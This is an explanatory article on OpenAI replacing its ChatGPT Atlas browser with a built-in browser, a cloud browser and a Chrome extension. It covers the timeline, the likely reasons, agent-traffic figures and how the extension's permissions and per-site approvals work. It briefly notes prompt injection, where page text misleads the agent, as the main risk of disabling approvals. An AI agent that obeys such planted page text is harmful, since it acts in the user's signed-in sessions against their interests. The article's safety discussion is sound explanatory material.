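# OpenAI's move from the ChatGPT Atlas browser to an extension for Google Chrome

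## What happened, and the terms needed to follow it

ChatGPT Atlas was a web browser from OpenAI, the maker of the ChatGPT assistant. OpenAI launched it in October 2025 and closed it on August 9, 2026. The company moved Atlas's features into the ChatGPT desktop app, which now has a built-in browser; a browser that runs on OpenAI's servers; and an extension, or add-on, for Google Chrome. On October 15, 2026, OpenAI announced an expanded version of the extension that lets ChatGPT read the pages a user has open in Chrome and, on request, click, type and send messages in them. Chrome belongs to Google, a competitor of OpenAI that has built its own assistant, Gemini, into the browser.

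### Browsers, extensions, agents and sessions

A browser is a program for using websites, such as Chrome, Apple's Safari or Microsoft Edge. It fetches and displays pages, keeps several open at once in tabs, and stores bookmarks, history and passwords. Few companies write a browser from scratch. Most start with Chromium, a Google-led project whose code is open-source, meaning anyone may copy and alter it. Chrome, Edge, Brave, Opera and Vivaldi are all built from Chromium. Atlas was too, according to a guide by ExpressVPN, a company that sells privacy software, so OpenAI's own browser still relied on Google's engineering.

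An extension is a small program that a user installs in a browser to add a feature, such as an ad blocker or a password manager. It can do only what the browser's maker allows, and Chrome shows the user the permissions it requires before installing it. An AI assistant requires many. *Codex Chrome extension*, OpenAI's manual for the add-on that connects its coding agent to Chrome, lists permissions including reading and changing the user's data on all websites, managing downloads, and reading the browsing history from every device on which the user has signed in. An assistant installed as an extension usually appears in a side panel, a strip beside the web page. OpenAI also calls its version side chat.

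An ordinary chatbot only answers questions, while an agent carries out a task in several steps. The agents discussed here do this by reading web pages, clicking and typing. ChatGPT offers these two kinds of help as separate modes, called Chat and Work. Work can stay with a task for hours, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026), the post that introduced it. Work uses technology from Codex, OpenAI's older agent for programmers. *ChatGPT gains control of Chrome tabs to fill forms and send messages* (Rijo, 2026) reproduces some of OpenAI's sample requests. One asks ChatGPT to compare three couches, open in three tabs, by size, material, delivery time and return policy, which requires only reading. Another requires an agent because it asks ChatGPT to fill out a registration form from an event brief and stop before submitting.

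Much of what people want done on the web requires a login. When someone enters a password, the website gives the browser a cookie, a small piece of data that the browser sends back with each later request so that the user doesn't have to log in again. The user now has a signed-in session, and whoever controls the tab can read mail, send messages or place orders as that user. Because some users would be exporting their cookies when Atlas closed, OpenAI's help page on the closure, *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work*, told them to treat cookie and session files as sensitive data and to share them only with someone they trust.

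### Four ways to give an assistant a browser

An AI company can put its agent in front of web pages in four ways, and OpenAI has tried them all.

- A standalone browser is a separate program for using the web, such as Chrome or Atlas.
- An extension works inside the browser that the user already has, with its open tabs and signed-in sessions.
- A built-in browser sits inside the assistant's desktop app and has its own tabs and logins.
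- A cloud browser runs on the AI company's servers, where the agent operates it.

The main practical difference between the extension and the built-in browser is whether ChatGPT can use the user's existing logins. Gangwar (2026), in *ChatGPT can now do more in Google Chrome*, gives the example of a user who wants ChatGPT to pull receipts from Gmail and submit them on an employer's reimbursement page. Through the extension, ChatGPT works in Chrome, where the user has probably already signed in to both sites. The built-in browser keeps its own cookies and does not use the Chrome profile, as OpenAI explains in *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app*, so the user has to sign in to both sites again inside the app.

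With a cloud browser, the user logs in on a remote computer. MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature* describes a session isolated from the user's own tabs, cookies, history and passwords. This requires an extra login, but the work continues after the user closes the app or turns off their own computer.

OpenAI recommends the built-in browser for public pages and websites still under development, and the extension for anything that needs an existing login. When a user describes a task in Work, on the web or on a phone, ChatGPT, rather than the user, decides whether to use the cloud browser, according to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*.

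### The order of events

- October 21, 2025: OpenAI launched Atlas worldwide on Apple's macOS, for free and paying users, and promised versions for Windows, iOS and Android. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025), subscribers to some paid plans also got a preview of agent mode, in which ChatGPT could open tabs and click through a task. It could not download files or install extensions.
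- March 2026: News came out that OpenAI was planning a single "super app" to hold ChatGPT, Codex and Atlas, as Engadget's *OpenAI's browser isn't dead, it just moved to the ChatGPT app* (2026) recalled in July.
- May 7, 2026: OpenAI released a Chrome extension for Codex on Macs and PCs. The company had already let Codex operate a whole computer and had noticed that most common workflows happened in the browser, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI's Codex Now Works in Chrome With New Extension* (2026).
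- July 9, 2026: OpenAI announced ChatGPT Work, a new desktop app with a built-in browser, a ChatGPT side panel in Chrome, and the end of Atlas, all in one post.
- July 30, 2026: OpenAI added questions across several open tabs to side chat, along with questions about YouTube videos and highlighted text. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT just got a major upgrade* dates the announcement to July 31.
- August 9, 2026: Atlas reached its closing date.
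- August 12, 2026: Anthropic, which makes the competing assistant Claude, brought Claude Cowork, its agent for office tasks, into the side panel of its own Chrome extension, Claude in Chrome.
- August 25, 2026: OpenAI's cloud browser began to work on some websites that require a login, for subscribers to the Plus and Pro plans, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026).
- August 26, 2026: Anthropic gave Claude Cowork a built-in browser.
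- August 31, 2026: OpenAI extended its extension to Edge, Brave, Opera and Vivaldi. The OpenAI notes list one exception, that Opera does not get side chat.
- October 15, 2026: OpenAI announced that ChatGPT could read a user's open Chrome tabs in Chat and control them in Work.
- November 13, 2026: OpenAI introduced a wallet for its "dots", always-on agents that each have a computer in the cloud. With it a dot can pay at a shop's checkout once the user has approved the purchase, according to OpenAI's *Nota Keluaran* (2026), the Malay edition of the company's release notes.

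The July post was mainly about ChatGPT Work. One sentence well down the page covered the closure of Atlas, and users had a month to leave. According to OpenAI's release notes, they could move cookies and passwords to the ChatGPT desktop app and bookmarks to Chrome. History and open tabs would not transfer automatically, so users had to save whatever they wanted to keep. In effect, OpenAI invited Atlas users to take their logins to its own app and do their everyday browsing in Google's. These instructions make it hard to see the closure as a withdrawal from the web.

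Engadget collected headlines from the day of the announcement that pronounced the ChatGPT browser dead, and responded that OpenAI had split Atlas across two products. OpenAI still has a browser, which opens from a button or keyboard shortcut inside the desktop app, but Engadget conceded that it is not a one-for-one replacement. People who used Atlas all day as an ordinary browser, turning to ChatGPT when needed, now have to choose between the browser in the ChatGPT desktop app and Chrome with the ChatGPT extension.

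The extension predates October 15. OpenAI announced the ChatGPT side panel in July, together with the closure of Atlas, as an update to an extension it already had, and the Codex version is two months older. Browser control already appears in the release notes for August 31, as something a user could ask for from the desktop app. In October, OpenAI pitched the extension to a wider audience, speaking of "bringing the power of computer use to anyone who uses Chrome" in a post that Rijo quotes. It also expanded the side panel to include both modes and the user's whole ChatGPT history. ChatGPT is now allowed to do more as well, including downloading files in the user's Chrome tabs, which OpenAI had ruled out for the agent in Atlas when that browser launched.

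It is less certain which users get all these features. OpenAI ended its October thread with "Available for all ChatGPT plans", which Gangwar took to cover every new feature, including for free users. Rijo was more careful, noting that anyone can download the extension for free but that OpenAI had not clearly said whether tab control works on every plan. Gangwar's reading is plausible, since Work has been open to free users in the desktop app since July. But Chrome Story's *How to Add the Official ChatGPT Chrome Extension* (2025), a guide whose author last checked it on November 9, 2026, cites OpenAI as saying that some features depend on the user's plan, region and workspace settings. The guide also warns that users could confuse the extension with OpenAI's other Chrome extension, ChatGPT search, which only sends what the user types in the address bar to ChatGPT instead of Google. ChatGPT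 search has no side panel and does not act on pages.

Anthropic kept its Chrome extension when it added a browser of its own, though its steps in August have led to a similar misunderstanding that it replaced one with the other. Claude Cowork came to the Chrome side panel two weeks before it got the built-in browser. Anthropic's *Using Claude in Chrome safely* lists the permissions that anyone installing the extension must grant, including one that lets Claude click buttons, type text and take screenshots in the user's browser.

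## Why OpenAI closed its own browser

OpenAI gave few reasons for closing Atlas, so most explanations come from journalists. To judge those explanations, a reader needs to know what the browser did, who could use it, and what OpenAI wanted from it.

### What Atlas did

Atlas looked and worked much like Chrome, with ChatGPT in the places where Google puts its search engine. On launch day, Oreskovic (2025) reported in *OpenAI unveils its Atlas web browser in a bid to supplant Google* that users could type a question for the chatbot, a search or a web address into a box in the middle of the start page. On any other page, they could open a sidebar and ask about what was on the screen. In OpenAI's demonstration, someone looking at running shoes asked whether they were suitable for a marathon. ChatGPT could also rewrite highlighted text in a form or document.

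An optional feature called browser memories let ChatGPT keep details from the pages a user visited and use them later. OpenAI's example was a job seeker asking for all the postings they had viewed in the past week and a summary of industry trends. Users could hide a site from ChatGPT with a switch in the address bar, and deleting the browsing history also deleted the memories that came from it.

Agent mode, open only to paying subscribers, could do tasks such as filling a grocery cart from a recipe. According to *ChatGPT Atlas*, OpenAI's release notes for the browser, the agent could not access saved passwords or autofill data, and users could run it logged out of all their accounts. Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about OpenAI's new browser*, a newsletter column written after a few hours with Atlas, predicted that the agent would shop for groceries "with excruciating slowness, and probably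 not to your specifications."

Atlas ran only on Macs. At the launch, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company wanted to reach Windows and mobile users "as quickly as we can," according to Axios' *OpenAI is launching a web browser called Atlas* (2025). BGR's *OpenAI Has Already Discontinued Its Controversial ChatGPT Atlas Browser* (2026) notes that OpenAI never released those versions, even as public tests. tbreak's *ChatGPT Atlas Is Dead* reports that OpenAI cancelled the Windows version.

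Even on the Mac, OpenAI spent much of the time Atlas was available adding features that ordinary browsers already had. It added vertical tabs and the option to make Google the default search engine in November 2025, separate profiles for work and home in December, tab groups in January 2026, and support for more than one ChatGPT login on March 10. OpenAI's release notes listed no later update as of July. Nine days after the March update, the company confirmed that it planned to merge its desktop products. It had probably wound down work on Atlas as a separate browser months before users heard about the closure.

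### What OpenAI hoped to gain

"The browser is already where a ton of work and life happens," Altman said in the launch broadcast, as Oreskovic reported. When Atlas came out, Chrome had about 3 billion users, according to *OpenAI Launches Atlas Browser, Challenging Google's Search Dominance* (2025). ChatGPT had some 800 million weekly users, many of whom used it through Chrome. Platformer saw this as a danger for OpenAI because Google would keep adding ChatGPT's capabilities to Chrome, and it described Atlas as an attempt to take users away before that happened.

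The column compared the plan to Google's history with search. Every search gives Google data to improve its results, a place to show an advertisement, and another chance to tie the user to its other products. A company that owns the place where people start can get these benefits many times a day. O'Brien and Liedtke (2025), in *OpenAI launches browser to compete with Google's Chrome*, likewise expected that a gateway to search would bring OpenAI traffic and advertising revenue.

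Others thought OpenAI mainly wanted information about its users. Daring Fireball's *Thoughts, Observations, and Links Regarding ChatGPT Atlas* (2025) argued that Atlas existed to give ChatGPT a view of a person's digital life that it couldn't otherwise get, not to be a better browser. *Don't Call It A Browser War*, from the research firm Forrester, noted that a company with its own browser can follow what users do outside the chatbot and handle their logins, which would make it easier for an agent to buy things.

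An extension can still show ChatGPT the pages a person has open, which preserves much of the personal context. But it can't make ChatGPT the first thing people see when they go online, because Google owns Chrome. OpenAI gave up that aim, the more ambitious of its two, when it closed Atlas.

Shares of Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell 3.6% on the news but finished the day down 2.2%. The partial recovery may have been a sign that the market wasn't very worried about the threat to Google, according to a column in the Taipei Times (2025).

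### What OpenAI said and what reporters inferred

OpenAI gave almost no explanation for closing Atlas in its announcement of July 9, 2026. It wrote that its new features built on what it had learned from Atlas and its users, and that it would begin retiring the standalone browser.

James Sun, who spoke for the browser team, listed the new browsing features on X that day and then wrote that "with all these updates, we are going to be sunsetting Atlas," according to Android Authority's *OpenAI is shutting down the ChatGPT Atlas browser* (2026). Here Sun presented the closure as a consequence of the new features but did not explain why OpenAI wanted them to replace Atlas.

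Sun gave reasons only when users pressed for them. In BGR's paraphrase, Sun said the team had found it much harder to get people to change browsers than to build features for the browser they already used. Sun also said that making a browser didn't make good use of OpenAI's strengths, its models and agents, and didn't fit the company's mission of making AI useful to everyone. Sun added that the ChatGPT app would never exactly recreate Atlas.

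OpenAI wrote on its help page about the closure that browsers need ongoing security maintenance and that it didn't want people to stay on one that might stop receiving updates. This explains why users should leave a discontinued browser, but not why OpenAI discontinued it.

Reporters looked for the motive in events four months earlier. In March 2026 Fidji Simo, then in charge of OpenAI's applications, told a company-wide meeting, "We cannot miss this moment because we are distracted by side quests." The Wall Street Journal reported the remark, and The Decoder's *OpenAI plans to merge ChatGPT, Codex, and Atlas browser* (2026) repeats it, along with complaints from current and former employees that the company had lost focus and moved computing power between teams at short notice. Simo wanted the company to concentrate on coding tools and business customers, and called the success of Anthropic,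 which had taken on far fewer projects, a "wake-up call."

On March 19 OpenAI confirmed a second Journal report, about its plan for a combined desktop "superapp." *OpenAI plans desktop 'superapp' to streamline user experience* (Méndez and Dey, 2026) quotes an internal note in which Simo wrote that "we were spreading our efforts across too many apps and stacks" and that this had slowed the company down and hurt quality. Anthropic already offered its chatbot, its coding agent and Claude Cowork in a single desktop app.

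Several outlets presented these events as one story in July. The Next Web's *OpenAI is killing its ChatGPT Atlas browser* (2026) described the closure as part of a wider cleanup that included ending OpenAI's Sora video app and shelving an "adult mode" for ChatGPT. Engadget objected to this use of the "side quests" remark because the new products didn't look like the work of a company that considered Atlas a distraction. It preferred the phrase used by TechCrunch's Rebecca Bellan, that "the browser is a feature, not the destination."

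Engadget's explanation is more convincing. In March OpenAI planned to put the browser inside its main product, which suggests it didn't consider the browser a side quest, and Simo never called Atlas one in published remarks. The plan to combine the apps is much stronger evidence, because OpenAI confirmed it and then carried it out.

### The case for closing Atlas

Sun's answers, Simo's note and the usual arguments about browsers add up to a case with four premises:

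- Few people will change their browser to get an AI assistant.
- What users valued in Atlas was ChatGPT, which OpenAI can deliver in other ways.
- A browser needs constant engineering and security updates.
- OpenAI had to concentrate on fewer products.

Arc, a browser from a startup called the Browser Company, had already run into people's reluctance to switch. The startup spent years rearranging the interface and explaining its ideas in blog posts and videos, but couldn't find features that would draw many people away from Chrome. Arc barely passed 1 million App Store downloads, according to Platformer, before the business software company Atlassian bought the startup for $610 million. That count leaves out downloads from the startup's website, but even several times that number would be tiny beside Chrome's 3 billion users. The sale price suggests that a browser company can be valuable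 even if its browser isn't widely used.

OpenAI started from a much stronger position than the Browser Company because hundreds of millions of people already used its chatbot, but they didn't need Atlas to keep using it. ChatGPT was available on the web, on phones and in a desktop app, and Atlas resembled Chrome so closely that Platformer couldn't see why anyone would switch. Semafor's *OpenAI's brand power fuels its entry into AI browser race* reported at the time that Bloomberg columnist Dave Lee gave Atlas "little chance of persuading a meaningful number of Chrome users to switch." Lee thought the $20-a-month subscription for agent mode would put people off, and that shopping directly through a chatbot would be smoother than having an AI click through websites.

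All this makes the premise plausible, but Atlas was a poor test of it. OpenAI never offered the browser on Windows or phones, so most Chrome users never had the option of switching to it.

People also probably came to Atlas for ChatGPT, since the browser had little else to recommend it. PCMag's reviewer, quoted by tbreak, concluded that "practically any other browser is better than Atlas for standard web surfing." It is less clear whether those people wanted an agent as well as a chatbot. The Decoder mentions reports that an agent mode OpenAI launched in 2025 lost most of its users because nobody knew what it was for. If low demand was the problem, putting the same kind of agent into Chrome would spare people from switching browsers but wouldn't make them want the agent. OpenAI has since bet that better models and a clearer purpose, office work, will create the demand.

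Building Atlas on Chromium, the Google-led code underneath it, was an engineering burden. In *How we built OWL, the new architecture behind our ChatGPT‑based browser, Atlas*, OpenAI staff members Rockot and Goodger (2025) explain that Chromium can take hours to download and build. It also changes continually, so the team kept its own alterations small in order to take in new versions quickly. The team ran Chromium as a separate process behind its own interface. Atlas therefore stayed open if Chromium crashed, and most engineers could use a ready-made copy of Chromium and build the app in minutes.

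OpenAI wrote the Atlas interface almost entirely with SwiftUI and AppKit, Apple's tools for making Mac software. This gave Atlas smooth animations and a fast start, but a Windows version would have needed an interface written largely from scratch. That may be part of why OpenAI never released one, though the company hasn't said so.

OpenAI still has to maintain a browser after closing Atlas. The one inside the ChatGPT desktop app has tabs, downloads, printing, autofill and support for password managers, and it needs security updates like any other. OpenAI saves work by maintaining one desktop app instead of an app and a separate browser, which is how Search Engine Land described the change. Maintenance is therefore a good reason not to keep two overlapping programs, but only a weak reason to stop making a browser altogether.

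The explanation with the best documentary support is that OpenAI wanted to concentrate its efforts, as Simo's note and the confirmed plan indicate. OpenAI also saw growth in Codex. In July it reported that Codex had more than 5 million weekly users, over 1 million of whom used it for work other than software development. OpenAI was short of computing power and worried about Anthropic, so it had an obvious reason to build on Codex. It now has fewer separate apps but hardly less browser work, because it maintains a built-in browser, a cloud browser and a Chrome extension.

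### How many people used Atlas

OpenAI published no user numbers or market share for Atlas, even in the announcement that gave the figures for Codex. It would probably have shared an impressive number, but the lack of figures doesn't show how Atlas did. Atlas may never have attracted many people, or it may have attracted them and lost them. It is also possible that Atlas did respectably on the Mac and OpenAI had a better use for the team.

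The nearest substitute is *State of Agentic Traffic* (2026), a monthly report from HUMAN Security, which detects automated visitors for website owners. The report estimates each product's share of the agent activity on those websites. Comet, in the table below, is a standalone AI browser from the startup Perplexity.

| Share of agent traffic, 2026 | May | July | August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comet | 47% | 47.1% | 40.7% |
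| Claude in Chrome | 18.6% | 24% | 22% |
| Atlas | 20.3% | 15.5% | 4.1% |
| ChatGPT Agent | nearly 9% | 6.1% | 19.8% |
| Codex | not listed | not listed | 7.3% |

Atlas was losing ground before OpenAI announced the closure. HUMAN Security found that Atlas's agent traffic fell by 9.2% between April and May, and that Anthropic's Chrome extension overtook it in June. Because these figures cover only agents, someone who used Atlas all day to read the news and occasionally ask ChatGPT a question would hardly register. They also come from a single security firm, and nearly all the agent traffic it records goes to shops, publishers and travel sites.

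PPC Land (2026), an advertising trade publication, suggested that OpenAI may have given up on a separate browser because Atlas trailed Comet. The traffic data only weakly support this, since Atlas held second place for months and Comet, the leader throughout, was also a standalone browser. The rise of Anthropic's Chrome extension is more suggestive, because it generated more agent activity than Atlas did. There is no evidence that OpenAI based its decision on either comparison.

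After Atlas closed, much of its activity seems to have moved to other OpenAI products. ChatGPT Agent's share of agent traffic more than tripled in August, and HUMAN Security offers the end of Atlas as one possible explanation. Atlas and ChatGPT Agent together accounted for 21.6% of agent traffic in July and 23.9% in August, when total agent traffic grew by 27%. Including Codex, OpenAI's August share was about 31%.

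### Failed product or rearranged product

According to tbreak, Atlas "never justified its existence as a standalone product." The Decoder's *OpenAI kills its Atlas browser after just eight months* (2026) placed it on a growing list of products OpenAI had dropped. The Next Web called the closure "less an admission of defeat than a bet" that people will spend their time in the assistant rather than the browser. Engadget similarly saw a change in OpenAI's strategy.

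The traffic figures support the view that OpenAI rearranged its products when it closed Atlas, at least for the agent. Agent activity from its products rose after the closure, and OpenAI still offers software for Windows and Mac that opens web pages and acts on them.

As a browser, though, Atlas failed, and Sun came close to conceding this when explaining the closure. Altman had introduced Atlas as a once-a-decade chance to rethink what a browser could be, as PPC Land recalled. Nine months later, OpenAI said it was ending Atlas because people didn't want to change browsers, and a new browser can't succeed unless they do. Engadget is right that OpenAI hasn't left the web, but the company has for now stopped competing to be where people start browsing.

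### What Atlas users had to move

People who had switched to Atlas now had to switch back. BGR found many of them unhappy, and one told Sun that the closure "isn't a great look" after OpenAI had promised Windows and mobile versions.

Bookmarks were the easiest to move because users could transfer them to Chrome in a single exported file. They might appear there in a folder called "Other bookmarks." Users had to save open tabs and history page by page. ChatGPT conversations were safe because OpenAI stores them separately from the browser's data.

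OpenAI's help page was confusing about signed-in sessions. OpenAI promised export options for cookies "where available," but also said that cookies and active sessions can't be imported into another browser, and elsewhere that Chrome might accept them through a "supported import path." Users moving from Atlas to Chrome were wise to expect to log in to every site again. The page has no instructions for browser memories, the feature that had depended most on people doing all their browsing in Atlas.

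## How the extension reads and controls Chrome tabs

People who left Atlas for Chrome can regain much of what Atlas's agent did by installing OpenAI's extension. ChatGPT's model runs on OpenAI's servers and can't reach the user's browser by itself. The extension sends the model the contents of a page, carries out the click or keystroke the model chooses, and sends back the result so the model can choose the next step.

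### Installation and the link to the desktop app

According to OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser*, the user first chooses Work in the ChatGPT desktop app, opens the list of plugins (which connect ChatGPT to other software), and installs the Chrome plugin. The user then adds the extension to the browser and accepts the permissions that Chrome lists. If setup worked, the extension shows "Connected."

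The extension needs the desktop app because Chrome doesn't let extensions start programs or look through folders on their own. An exception called native messaging lets an extension exchange messages with a desktop program that has registered to do so. *Codex for Chrome* (2026), an independent technical guide, describes this as the channel between the Codex extension and the Codex app. The channel can carry a request typed in the app to a Chrome tab, and the tab's text back to the app.

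Several faults in OpenAI's troubleshooting list for the Codex extension come from this two-part design. If the extension reports a missing native host, it can't find the desktop program, and OpenAI recommends removing the plugin and adding it again. The connection also fails if the user installed the extension in one Chrome profile and is browsing in another, because each profile has its own extensions. Sometimes only one conversation loses its connection, and starting a new conversation may fix the problem.

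The desktop app may have become less important in October. *What ChatGPT reading your Chrome tabs means for you* (Owen, 2026) cites a report by The Verge that users can bring Chrome tabs into a conversation from ChatGPT's website as well as the app. But when OpenAI added support for other browsers in August, it told users to update the desktop app before setting up the extension. Anyone who wants ChatGPT to control tabs should probably install both the app and the extension.

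### The permissions

OpenAI's manual for the Codex version lists eight permissions that Chrome may ask the user to accept. It gives little more than their names, so the table adds what each one allows.

| Permission | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| Access the page debugger | Inspecting a page's code, taking pictures of it, and sending it clicks and keystrokes |
| Read and change data on all websites | Reading the text of any page and altering it, for example by filling in a box |
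| Read and change browsing history on all signed-in devices | Finding a page the user visited earlier, even on another computer |
| Read and change bookmarks | Looking up, adding or rearranging saved pages |
| Manage downloads | Starting a download and checking that it has finished |
| View and manage tab groups | Keeping the agent's tabs together and sorting the user's own |
| Communicate with cooperating native applications | Exchanging messages with the desktop app |
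| Display notifications | Alerting the user while they are doing something else |

The page debugger is the most powerful of these. Web developers use it to find faults in a site by examining a page's code, watching what the page sends and receives, and imitating a visitor's clicks and typing, and an agent needs the same abilities. Google's *Permissions list* shows that requesting the debugger triggers two warnings, one about the debugger itself and one about reading and changing data on all websites. Any extension that uses the debugger therefore has to ask for access to every site, even if its user wants help with only one.

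Chrome asks the user to accept these permissions when they install the extension. The permissions don't separate reading a page from acting on it, so an extension that can read a bank balance can technically also click the transfer button. Users rely on OpenAI's own software to stop ChatGPT from clicking in Chat mode and to make it ask before using a new site.

### Approving each site

By default, the agent asks before it interacts with a website for the first time. The user can allow the site for the current chat, allow it permanently, or refuse. According to OpenAI's manual, the approval applies to a host, the part of a web address such as example.com, rather than to a single page. Someone who approves a webmail site so the agent can find one receipt therefore also approves access to the rest of the mailbox.

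Permanently approved sites go on an allowlist, and the user can add others to a blocklist. If the user removes a site from either list, the agent asks about it again. The ChatGPT desktop app shows the allowed sites under its "Computer use" settings, next to Chrome. Another setting stops the agent from asking about any website, and OpenAI labels it "Elevated Risk." The main risk is prompt injection, in which text on a page misleads the agent.

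The June manual described stricter rules for browsing history. The agent had to ask the user each time before reading it, and the user couldn't grant permanent access. OpenAI explained that history can reveal search terms and the addresses of a company's internal pages, including those from other devices.

Companies can set tighter limits for their employees. OpenAI's *Manage browser and computer use in your Enterprise workspace* describes per-website rules that separately control access, uploads, downloads and use of the debugger. An administrator could let the agent read a supplier's website but not upload files to it, or block every site except a few approved ones. If two rules conflict, the blocking rule applies, and an employee's approval can't override it.

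Administrators also decide whether an ordinary approval lasts for a whole conversation or only for the work that follows a single message. With the shorter setting, an employee who asks the agent to correct a form it has just filled in may have to approve the site again. This is safer but would soon become tiresome, which is presumably why OpenAI also offers automatic review. Software then checks what OpenAI calls "eligible" actions in place of the user, but OpenAI doesn't define which actions are eligible. Administrators can turn automatic review off entirely or for particular sites.

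### Reading in Chat, acting in Work

In the desktop app or on ChatGPT's website, a user adds Chrome to a conversation by typing @ and selecting it. Owen advises closing sensitive tabs first and assuming that any open tabs enter the chat at that point. Inside Chrome, the user can open ChatGPT from the toolbar and ask about the page beside it.

In Chat, ChatGPT can then gather information from the tabs and answer. Several of the sample prompts that Rijo reproduces from the technology site 9to5Google require only this, such as finding which of several pricing plans meets the user's requirements or explaining an article's main argument in plain English. If ChatGPT misreads a page in Chat, the user gets a wrong answer, but nothing on the website changes.

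Other prompts require ChatGPT to read pages and then take an action. For one, it has to read vendors' pages in several tabs and type their prices, features and links into a comparison spreadsheet. Another asks it to compare contractors and draft an email to the most suitable one. Chat can write that email, but sending it through the user's webmail requires Work.

Work acts on a page by repeating a few steps. ChatGPT receives the page as text, a screenshot or both, chooses an action, and has the extension perform it. ChatGPT then checks the page again, because a click may have opened a menu, loaded a new page or produced an error message. A form with 20 fields can take dozens of rounds, which helps explain why agents are often slow at tasks a person finds simple.

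The agent can work in one tab while the user keeps reading in another. When OpenAI launched the Codex extension, Neowin's *OpenAI Codex can now work directly in Chrome on macOS and Windows* reported that it could work across several tabs in the background. Thurrott's *OpenAI Brings Codex to Google Chrome* contrasts this with Computer Use, the OpenAI feature that operates whole desktop programs and takes over the user's active browsing session.

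Chrome puts the agent's tabs in a tab group, a labelled cluster in the row of tabs at the top of the window. *Codex for Chrome* explains that each conversation gets its own group. This makes it easier to see what the agent is doing and to close its tabs afterwards. But a tab group offers no protection, because the agent is still signed in to the same sites as the user.

ChatGPT may also do part of a browser task without the browser. According to OpenAI's manual, Codex can use a plugin when one exists for the service and turn to Chrome when it needs a site where the user is logged in. In one of OpenAI's October prompts, the user asks ChatGPT to fill in a new dentist's form in Chrome and add the appointment to their work and personal calendars. ChatGPT needs the extension to fill in the form, but it could update the calendars through its Google Calendar plugin, which has let users connect more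 than one account since August.

### One request from start to finish

OpenAI's prompt about filling out a registration form from an event brief is a good example because it requires both reading and acting, and because the user sets a limit. OpenAI hasn't published a log of this request, but its documentation suggests that it would go roughly like this:

1. The user opens the brief in one tab and the form in another, opens ChatGPT beside the form, switches to Work and types the request. In the desktop app, the user would choose Chrome with the @ sign first.
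2. ChatGPT asks to use any site that the user hasn't approved. The brief and the form may be on different hosts, in which case it needs two approvals.
3. ChatGPT reads the brief and picks out details such as the event's name, date and number of guests.
4. It reads the form and matches those details to the fields.
5. It types in the boxes and chooses from the menus, checking the page as it goes. Choosing "company" over "individual," for example, might make new fields appear.
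6. It stops, and the user checks the answers and presses the submit button.

The brief may not contain everything the form asks for, such as the organiser's phone number. Gangwar reports that ChatGPT can fill out forms with information from the user's chat history and connected plugins. This saves the user from looking things up, but an answer from an old conversation could be out of date. The answers that aren't in the brief therefore need the most careful checking.

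To let the extension upload a file to a form, such as a logo, the user has to turn on "Allow access to file URLs" on the extension's details page, because Chrome otherwise doesn't let extensions read files on the computer. In the Codex manual, OpenAI tells users to change this setting and then start the task again.

"Stop before submitting" is an instruction that the model could misinterpret. Some forms save each answer as soon as someone types it, and others send a page of answers when the visitor clicks "Next." ChatGPT would have to recognise that such a click submits those answers. The administrator settings cover access, uploads, downloads and the debugger, but not form submission, so an administrator who wanted to rule out submissions on a site would have to block the site.

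OpenAI builds in some confirmations. For example, it says that when Work uses the cloud browser, ChatGPT always asks before consequential actions such as completing a payment or a reservation. But ChatGPT might not treat signing up for a free event as consequential, even if the sign-up commits the user's employer to sending ten people, so it makes sense to state the limit in the prompt.

### From a programmers' tool to a general one

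The extension began as a tool mainly for software developers. In the May announcement, which Thurrott quotes, OpenAI said that Codex could take on more of the user's "browser dev work," such as testing web apps and using Chrome's developer tools. Users gave it instructions in the Codex app and saw the results in Chrome. Neowin also mentioned uses outside programming, such as complex data entry and checking dashboards, and OpenAI's examples included updating a customer's record in Salesforce, a sales database, from call notes.

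The July 9 side panel let people ask ChatGPT about a page without leaving it. The July 30 update let them refer to several tabs at once, which, as Tom's Guide pointed out, saved them from constantly copying and pasting text into a chat. Both updates were mainly for asking questions, and OpenAI aimed them at a much wider group than the Codex extension's first users.

OpenAI's guide from the end of August says that ChatGPT in the side panel can answer questions and also work on the page beside it by changing filters, opening a report or filling out a form. The October announcement included sorting the user's tabs, but the May listing in the Chrome Web Store already offered to "organize and clean up your tabs." The June list of permissions also covers everything OpenAI announced in October, including downloads and tab groups.

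The more useful change in October was adding the whole chat history to the side panel. Someone who had discussed a home renovation with ChatGPT a month earlier could reopen that conversation beside the contractors' websites. According to Rijo, the store listing now describes the extension as a way to "control your browser with ChatGPT."

The product changed so quickly that many online instructions describe an older version. The extension's name is also inconsistent, since OpenAI's July help page on the built-in browser still uses "Codex Chrome extension," while its page for administrators, as of November, uses "ChatGPT Chrome extension." The table compares the instructions from May and June with OpenAI's later pages.

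| Instruction in May or June | Does it still apply? |
|---|---|
| Start the setup in the Codex app | No. Start in Work in the ChatGPT desktop app |
| Use Chrome, because other browsers won't work | No. OpenAI added four more in August |
| Type @Chrome to send a task to the browser | Yes |
| Approve each new site, or put it on a list | Yes, but automatic review can handle some actions |
| Approve access to history each time | Probably not in every case |
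| Turn on access to file URLs before uploading | Probably. OpenAI has announced no change |

In June, OpenAI wrote that browsing history had no "always allow" option. In its November page for administrators, it wrote that employees may be able to save approvals across all websites for history, uploads, downloads and full use of the debugger. OpenAI seems to have relaxed one of its strictest rules, at least for business customers, so users who remember the old rule may want to check their saved approvals.

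### Plans, countries and browsers

Free users can probably use Work to control their Chrome tabs, since they already have it in the desktop app and OpenAI's guide to the Chrome plugin doesn't mention a paid plan.

When OpenAI introduced Work on July 9, it left the Free and Go plans out of the rollout on the web and on phones. The side panel in Chrome isn't quite the website or the desktop app, so it isn't clear whether people on those plans can use Work there. OpenAI's release notes for October 15 don't mention the extension. A free user who can't find Work in the side panel could try giving the task to Chrome from the desktop app.

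Usage limits and the choice of models still depend on the user's plan. GPT-6.1 Sol, which OpenAI introduced in September as better at using computers, went first to Pro subscribers and then to the Plus, Business, Enterprise and Edu plans. OpenAI did not list the Free or Go plans. A free user may therefore have the same browser controls as a subscriber but a model that is worse at using them.

OpenAI hasn't named any country where ChatGPT is available but the extension isn't. It said in July that Work was available in all supported regions. The Codex extension has also reached the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom and Switzerland, where OpenAI often introduces features late. For example, Pro users there couldn't use its dots at launch. A report that a new ChatGPT feature excludes those countries may therefore not be about the extension.

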